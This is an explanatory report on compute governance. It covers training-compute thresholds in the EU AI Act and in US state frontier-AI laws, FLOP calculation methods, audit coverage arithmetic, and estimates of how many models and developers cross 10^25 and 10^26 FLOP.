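# How compute governance and audits of AI developers scale as AI capabilities grow

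## What compute is and how regulators use it

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power that goes into it. Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, and since 2023 several governments have used the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which companies must give them information. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold typically has to notify an authority, test the model and protect it from theft. Other laws and proposals add independent audits, records of where chips go and visits to the data centres that house them. These checks take staff time, and the computing power being monitored more than doubles each year. Much of the debate is about whether the checks can keep up with that growth.

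### Compute, chips and data centres

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. This takes an enormous number of simple calculations. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs used in training is the model's training compute.

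That total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rating the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip, running for a week. The chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so over the week's 604,800 seconds it performs up to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips and weeks gives the total for a training run. At the chip's rated speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, needs about 53,000 A100s for one week or 5,300 for ten. In practice it needs more chips or more time, because chips seldom sustain their rated speed. The 10^26 FLOP threshold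 in California's frontier AI law is ten times as large.

Unlike an ordinary processor, an AI chip does huge numbers of these sums in parallel. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, which are warehouses with very large power and cooling systems. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and a plot larger than 450 soccer fields.

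Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second. At full speed, the whole site would perform 10^26 operations in under ten hours, though a real training run would take longer.

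A trained model uses compute every time it answers a question or carries out a task. This inference compute includes the extra computation that newer models spend on reasoning before they answer. One request takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that inference over a model's life can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did. The same chips can often be used for either, so an outsider who counts a company's chips learns how much computing the company could do, but not what computing it did.

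### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance, because it has to arrange and pay for the chips. Governments could instead have picked out risky models by their abilities, their number of users or an estimate of the harm they might cause, which are closer to what regulators care about. But nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release, and risk is even harder to estimate. Heim and Koessler base much of their case for compute on this difference. They argue that a first filter has to use something that people can measure easily and early, and compute is the best candidate they find.

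Training compute is useful to regulators because it is related to capability. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error). Loss falls as compute grows, provided data and parameters grow to match. Ability at real tasks also rises, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, as with how often a self-driving car crashes. On either view, a compute figure gives a regulator a rough idea of how capable a model will be but little warning of its specific abilities.

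Compute also depends on hardware that few firms can make. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest designers of AI chips had sold about 20 million of them by the end of 2025, and about half were Nvidia's. Huawei builds its chips through a manufacturing chain separate from TSMC's and accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

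A regulator who wants to know where computing power is needs to ask only a few companies. Training data and algorithms are harder to track because anyone can copy them. Firms that rent out chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used without revealing the customer's trade secrets. Because the largest training runs cost many millions of dollars, a high compute threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

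The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made this criticism in 2024 and argued that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler think she misjudges what thresholds are for, but they concede that some high-compute models will be harmless, some small ones will be dangerous, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They conclude that a threshold should determine which models get a closer look, but generally not which safeguards a company must finally adopt. A threshold used this way only identifies models, so protecting the public depends on how people act on that information. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well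 as the cutoff.

### The chain of oversight

Lawmakers set a threshold for training compute and initially rely on developers to calculate which of their own models are above it. In the EU, developers notify the European Commission when a model exceeds the threshold.

Developers also report to regulators. Under the EU AI Act, a company with a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. A US executive order of October 2023 required similar reports to the federal government, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025, and the American duties tied to compute thresholds now come from the states.

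After a developer reports, auditors check whether its claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. Auditors are independent specialists from private firms or research organisations. Bommasani and colleagues describe their approach as "trust but verify", in which companies disclose information and outsiders get the access and legal protection they need to test it.

Inspectors would then check how many chips a data centre holds and whether the chips are being used as the developer says. For AI training, such inspections exist mostly in proposals. The closest existing measure is export control, through which US officials restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

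In the last step, an authority can punish a breach, such as the Commission in the EU or the attorney general in California. It can act only on what the earlier steps reveal. If a developer never reports a model, no auditor will examine it, and the authority cannot fine the developer for a breach that nobody has found.

### The scaling problem as a ratio

After the threshold, the workload at each link comes down to hours. Suppose that a body has H hours of checking available in a year and N things to check, and that each takes h hours. Then

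coverage = H / (N × h)

with a ceiling of 100%. The things may be models, developers, chips or sites. For an invented example, take twelve auditors who each work 1,500 hours a year, which makes 18,000 hours. They face 30 models, and a proper audit takes 600 hours, so they can cover every one. Now let the number of models grow 2.5 times in a year, to 75, while everything else stays the same. Coverage drops to 40%. After another year of such growth it is 16%.

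The auditors' employer can get back to 100% in the first of those years in four ways:

- It can add capacity, by raising the staff from 12 to 30.
- It can check fewer things, if lawmakers raise the threshold until only 30 models remain above it.
- It can check each model less deeply, at 240 hours instead of 600.
- It can make checks cheaper, so that 240 hours buy what 600 used to, for instance through standard report formats or automated tests.

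The ratio is the same in every case, but the level of protection may not be. Raising the threshold removes 45 models from oversight, which does little harm if society can now handle the risks those models pose, but a great deal if it can't. The loss of protection from shallower audits is harder to notice because it doesn't show up in the number of audits completed.

Measuring audit coverage also requires knowing the total number of models that matter. An authority that counts only the models developers have reported to it can reach 100% and still miss the rest. If a threshold catches 60% of the models that matter and auditors examine half of those, actual coverage is 30%. Coverage also depends on the unit being counted. Epoch AI tracks data centres using satellite images and building permits, and in September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according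 to *AI data centers*. The share of all sites would be different, because the tracked sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000.

### How fast the thing overseen grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026). In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Bogaart and colleagues mention signs of a further slowdown since, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The figures are estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. This leaves the amount of computing power quite uncertain, but it affects the growth rate less, as long as the estimates are consistently too high or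 consistently too low.

Quarterly sales measure newly added computing power, but an overseer has to deal with everything installed. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the installed total will soon grow at the same rate, and about 60% of it will always be less than a year old. A perfect census of the world's AI chips would therefore cover only 40% of the installed computing power a year later.

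Regulators' workload need not grow as fast as computing power. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so 2.5 times the computing power takes only about 1.6 times as many chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more units in its third quarter of 2026 than in its second, but twice the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The work of registering chips one by one would grow only with the number of chips. The work of inspecting sites might grow more slowly still, because computing is increasingly concentrated in giant facilities. The record for capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth in computing power is a bigger problem for thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which puts more models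 over any fixed threshold.

The world's capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). Newer chips account for much of the gap, because they run agents better than their raw operation counts suggest, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. This growth affects h, the hours each check takes, more than N, because a developer with the same number of models as last year may have several times as much agent activity inside the company and among its customers. If activity at one developer grew 4.6-fold, a reviewer who spent the same hours reading its logs at the same speed would cover a share of them about 22% as large as a year earlier.

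## How compute thresholds are set, calculated and changed

A compute threshold is useful only if developers can tell whether a model will cross it, preferably before training starts. They can work this out by counting either the arithmetic operations that training requires or the operations that their chips perform.

### Calculating training compute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

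C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 in American state laws.

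A token counts every time the model processes it in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding account of how the Commission will apply the AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is then about 10 trillion, and the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these, P has to be the number of parameters active for one token, because counting all the parameters can make the result several times too high.

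The hardware method uses a different formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Total compute in FLOP is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the share of that speed the chips sustain in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take them about 290 days, or about 29 days with 100,000 chips.

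Peak speed is easy to get wrong, because chips calculate faster when they work with less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained with 16-bit numbers but used the 8-bit speed in its calculation would get about double the true amount of compute.

The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact method is not critical as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. The margin matters mostly for models close to the threshold.

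An outsider can check a developer's compute figure by calculating it both from the chips and running time and from the model's size and data, since a false figure would have to fit both. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists this comparison among possible ways to verify the figure. For training runs that nobody has declared, where the comparison is no help, the study discusses protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

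### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU has two compute thresholds for models. The lower one helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It chose that figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

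The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, concerns systemic risk. The Act's strictest model rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, so compute serves as evidence of capability, which is the legal test.

The company responsible for a model, which EU law calls the provider, must estimate the model's training compute before the large pre-training run, the stage in which the model acquires its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, it must keep counting, because later training adds to the total. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after that run as part of the same model's life. Several versions can therefore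 share one notification, which reduces the number of models to oversee, and a model can exceed the threshold after its release.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, such as with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. The duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

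The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 therefore has a much better chance of rebuttal than it would have had in 2023. This reduces the effect of an old threshold but takes staff time. The Commission must assess each case and give reasons, and before a refusal it must let the provider see the file and respond to a draft decision. As more ordinary models cross 10^25, officials could spend much of their time on the models that matter least.

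The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation could cover a small but dangerous model, but only after somebody has noticed it and gathered evidence about it.

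### What counts towards the EU total

Providers must generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including pre-training and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute used to build each one.

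Safety tests do not count toward a model's training compute, and neither do failed experiments that informed the researchers but did not contribute to the model. Providers can also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores a language model's answers during training.

The exemption for distillation leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gets much of its ability from the teacher, but the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. Suppose a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10^24, including generating the teacher's outputs. The student would be at half the EU threshold. If the same company made both, the Commission might still treat the student as a later stage of the teacher's lifecycle, since it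 mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but it is unclear how that fits with the exemption. If a different company made the student, the Commission would probably have to designate it.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They pointed out that scaling laws describe pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model many times, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training (14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model). The last point gets weaker as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If such gains take so little compute,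 a threshold will largely miss them even if developers have to count that compute.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

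The Commission made this test proportional because running the same new data through a larger model takes more compute. It accepted that few modifications may cross the threshold at present. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute, so compute is a poor guide to which modifications are dangerous. If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the threshold, the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the company must notify the Commission.

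A model that stays inside the company may still fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The Commission's examples include internal use that is essential to providing a product to others.

### The American state laws

American duties based on compute come from three state laws: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

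All three set the threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds means that a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the threshold to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change.

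A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small AI laboratory owned by a conglomerate with that much revenue therefore counts as large as soon as it starts training such a model. An independent developer with little revenue still has the lighter duties.

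These laws classify a model as a frontier model only if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or dangerous it is. Officials don't have to assess rebuttals or make designations, as they do in the EU, but they also can't correct a misclassification. The Illinois text also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, and it leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 model must count the original training run as its own.

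Lawyers disagree about whether New York's law has an additional test. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the New York law also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' definitions as "materially identical". The disagreement may have arisen because the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a cost test, and lawmakers later revised the bill.

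A cost test would matter more as computing gets cheaper. On the chips in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a run of that size costs more than $100 million only if a chip-hour costs more than about $1.44. Below that price, a model could meet the compute test but not the cost test.

Under the interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever the developer is based. That includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

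### How lawmakers can change the figures

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it do this through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update.

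By December 2026 the Commission had not used this power to change the figure. Its *Article 51* page, which shows the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, although the EU had by then amended other parts of the Act. Pressure for a change had been growing for more than a year. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

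An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

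California, Illinois and New York set their compute thresholds in statute. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and the legislature then decides. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must publish a yearly report from January 2029 that includes any changes it recommends to the law. New York's law allows more rulemaking, through an office in its Department of Financial Services, but changing the 10^26 figure would probably still require legislation. None of the three states had changed its threshold by December 2026.

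These procedures are slow compared with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate has held since EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, training compute has multiplied by 125 in three years. A threshold that equalled the largest training run then would be less than 1% of the largest run now. Even during an 18-month procedure, compute would grow 11-fold, slightly more than the tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and the American one. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, so that updates would not depend on political pressure building up first.

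A review would still have to settle whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler saw good reasons for both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it are that experience may show that models just above the line pose little risk, and that cheaper computing brings in smaller companies that can less easily afford the duties. Society's defences also matter, because a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once most organisations have fixed them. The French and German argument about the burden on companies supports a higher threshold only if the models that would drop out are reasonably safe, which cannot be determined from compute figures.

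### Four designs compared

Lawmakers can also replace or supplement the fixed number with other kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, stays the same until someone changes it. A relative threshold changes with the size of the largest training run so far. A developer-based threshold depends on the company, such as its revenue, and a capability-based threshold depends on what the model can do in tests. The table applies each type to four hypothetical models. Its relative threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, which is model A's.

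| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's revenue | Absolute: above 10^25 | Relative: above 5 × 10^25 | Developer: above $500 million | Capability: dangerous ability in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | in | in | in | in |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | in | in | out | in |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | $50 billion | in | out | in | out |
| D | 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | out | out | in | in |

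The absolute threshold is the easiest to apply, and the regulator has little to do until it receives a notification. As computing gets cheaper, however, more models like C cross the threshold, and the regulator's workload grows even if the number of dangerous models does not. The threshold also misses D, which could be a distilled model or the product of better algorithms.

A relative threshold keeps the workload steadier, because only models close to the record remain in scope. However, models can leave scope without becoming safer. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold in the example reaches 1.25 × 10^27 after two years, and A and B both drop out. Even a model that set the record would drop out about 17 months later. The design suits a regulator that worries mainly about abilities nobody has seen before. It works poorly for fixed dangers, because a model that can help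 someone build a biological weapon can still do so after a rival trains a larger one. The regulator also needs to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

With a developer-based threshold, the workload depends on the number of companies, which is small and changes slowly. A single review could cover everything a company is doing, including models it has not released. Revenue is a poor measure, however. A young company can raise billions from investors before it sells much, so a revenue test misses model B. The test also covers any harmless model that a rich company makes. The American states limit this problem by applying the revenue test only to companies that exceed 10^26. Under their rules, model A's developer is the only one in the table with the full duties. Model B's developer has lighter duties, and model D is not covered.

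A capability-based threshold is closest to what regulators care about, but it takes the most work, because somebody has to test all four models to find out that C is harmless. It will also miss any ability the testers fail to bring out and any model its developer keeps from them. The EU's legal definition is based on capability, but the Commission has left the benchmarks to be specified in later delegated acts. Its research centre published studies in October 2025 that examined safety benchmarks and a model's reach among users as criteria for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis reported that the Commission's note of early 2026 then listed the systemic-risk criteria among its low-priority items.

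Combining the designs is attractive because each misses different models. In the California report on frontier AI policy, Bommasani and colleagues preferred compute to other measures of development cost, but thought lawmakers should combine it with other metrics for most purposes. They considered risk evaluation results and a model's observed effects promising, but acknowledged practical problems with both.

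The way lawmakers combine the measures greatly affects the regulator's workload. If a model must meet two tests, as it must for the full duties to apply in the American states, the regulator has fewer cases but misses every model that either test misses. If meeting one of two tests is enough, as in the EU, where a model can qualify through its compute or by designation, the regulator misses fewer dangerous models but has more cases. A regulator can also apply the tests in sequence, using one that takes little work to select models and one that takes more to examine them.

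### Is compute the right first test?

Heim and Koessler proposed such a sequence in 2024, when they argued for using compute as a first filter. They considered several measures that track risk more closely, including effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms, so that a model trained twice as efficiently counts as if it had used twice the compute. They rejected it for the first step because it is much harder to measure. They also argued that compute is hard to game, since a developer that uses less of it will normally get a weaker model. For later steps, they suggested adding capability tests to catch the most capable models, and the number of users to catch the most widely used.

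With a given model design and training method, a developer has to give up capability to stay under a compute threshold, but it can avoid this by improving its methods. Heim and Koessler regarded such improvement as gradual enough for regulators to follow by updating the threshold. Their case is weaker if updates are slow, and the EU's experience so far suggests that they are.

The think tank CERRE (2025) has a different objection to the EU's thresholds. It regards the single compute figure as a significant departure from the AI Act's original neutrality between technologies. The Act's duties at first depended on what an AI system was for and where people used it, but lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. Under the compute figure, developers of two models with the same abilities can have different duties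 because one model took more computing to train.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that American security policy judges the danger of an AI system by how much computing went into it, while real weapons often need very little. One example is the Ukrainian military, which uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A compute threshold misses such systems but catches large models that have nothing to do with weapons.

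These examples are evidence against using compute to decide what is dangerous in general, and against relying on chip export controls to keep AI out of weapons. They are weaker evidence against the EU and state thresholds, because small targeting systems are not general-purpose models and the AI Act excludes systems for purely military use. Heim and Koessler relied partly on other laws to cover dangerous models that need little compute.

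Gupta and Reddie's argument about politics applies more directly to the thresholds. They argue that if a rule does not define the harm it is meant to prevent, officials have no evidence by which to judge a change, and the debate turns into bargaining over industrial interests. Their main example is the Commerce Department's January 2025 framework controlling exports of AI chips and model weights. Within four months, the department announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy rather than the risks of misuse. The pressure from France and Germany to raise the EU threshold looks similar. The EU is somewhat better protected because its law at least specifies that compute is meant to indicate capability.

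Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by a system's capability and intended use, and measure it with regularly updated tests that take account of data, algorithms and compute together. A regulator could learn much more about a particular system from such tests than from its operation count. But the tests would not show the regulator which systems to test or alert it to a model still in training, the two purposes for which Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold.

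## How many models and developers the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's latest list of very large models, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 publicly known models that probably met the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Another 22 probably fell short, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they met it. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws.

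Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a run, the top scorers on public benchmarks, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These searches would miss a model that its developer never announced.

Epoch AI tries to count training runs rather than products, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B appear once. This is hard to do consistently. The list has separate entries for o1 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built on an earlier frontier model. If that model was GPT-4o, which has its own entry, the list contains 31 distinct large training runs.

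The 33 models come from only 12 developers. OpenAI developed eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together make up 58% of the total. Four developers, including Saudi Aramco and Huawei, have one each. This concentration helps an overseer with checks it can do once per company, such as security reviews, but not with tests of each model's abilities.

The list has two models above 10^26, each from a different developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. This change could leave even fewer developers with the full duties, but it affects only those with revenue between the two figures.

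A developer can release many models and still have none on the list. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, counts 95 "notable" models for 2025, using Epoch AI's database. Notable models are mostly those that set records, gained many users or citations, or have historical importance. Alibaba released 11 of the 95, behind only OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12, but no Alibaba model is among the 33. DeepSeek, another well-known Chinese developer, has no model among them either.

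### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of the speculative entries, it gives no compute figure, only reasons to think that the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The main difficulty is that developers have stopped publishing the numbers used to calculate training compute. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Compute was among the low-scoring categories.

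Epoch AI therefore uses whatever evidence it can get. Inflection, a start-up, published the compute figure for its Inflection-2 model. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI calculated compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, and for GPT-4 it used the number of chips and the length of the run. For Mistral Large, it estimated the hours of chip time by dividing the training cost by a cloud company's hourly price for chips.

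When even this much is unavailable, Epoch AI works backwards from how well the model performs:

1. It collects benchmark scores for the model and for other models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to score. It leaves out known models that got less from their compute than Meta's Llama 3 family, because the models it wants to estimate are probably more efficient than that.
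3. It reads off the amount of compute that matches the model's score on each benchmark, and takes the median.

Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 times the true amount. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error that would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

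The method also fails for reasoning models, which now matter most. They get some of their performance from extra inference compute, so a high score no longer indicates a particular amount of training compute, and Epoch AI does not apply the method to them. Video models lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares the quality of their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP.

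In its wider database, Epoch AI labels each estimate by its likely error. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. A "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore covers a range from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, which starts below the EU threshold and ends above the American one.

Errors of this size matter little when a model is far from a threshold. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would still exceed 10^26 if the true figure were a third of that. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but it thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so one of the two models listed above the American threshold may be below it. Inflection-2.5 is on the list because of a judgement call. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute,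 which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much.

A regulator can ask a developer for its records instead of guessing from benchmarks, but it has to know which developer to ask. If a company has not notified the regulator of any models, outside estimates like these may be the only evidence the regulator has.

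### Two forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of large models to 2030. When Epoch AI published the paper that May, it knew of only one other detailed forecast, which came out in April and ran to 2028.

The April forecast starts with the total amount of AI computing in the world, projects how fast it will grow, and estimates what share goes into training instead of serving users. It then spreads the training compute across models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data on past models, and counts how many models end up above each threshold.

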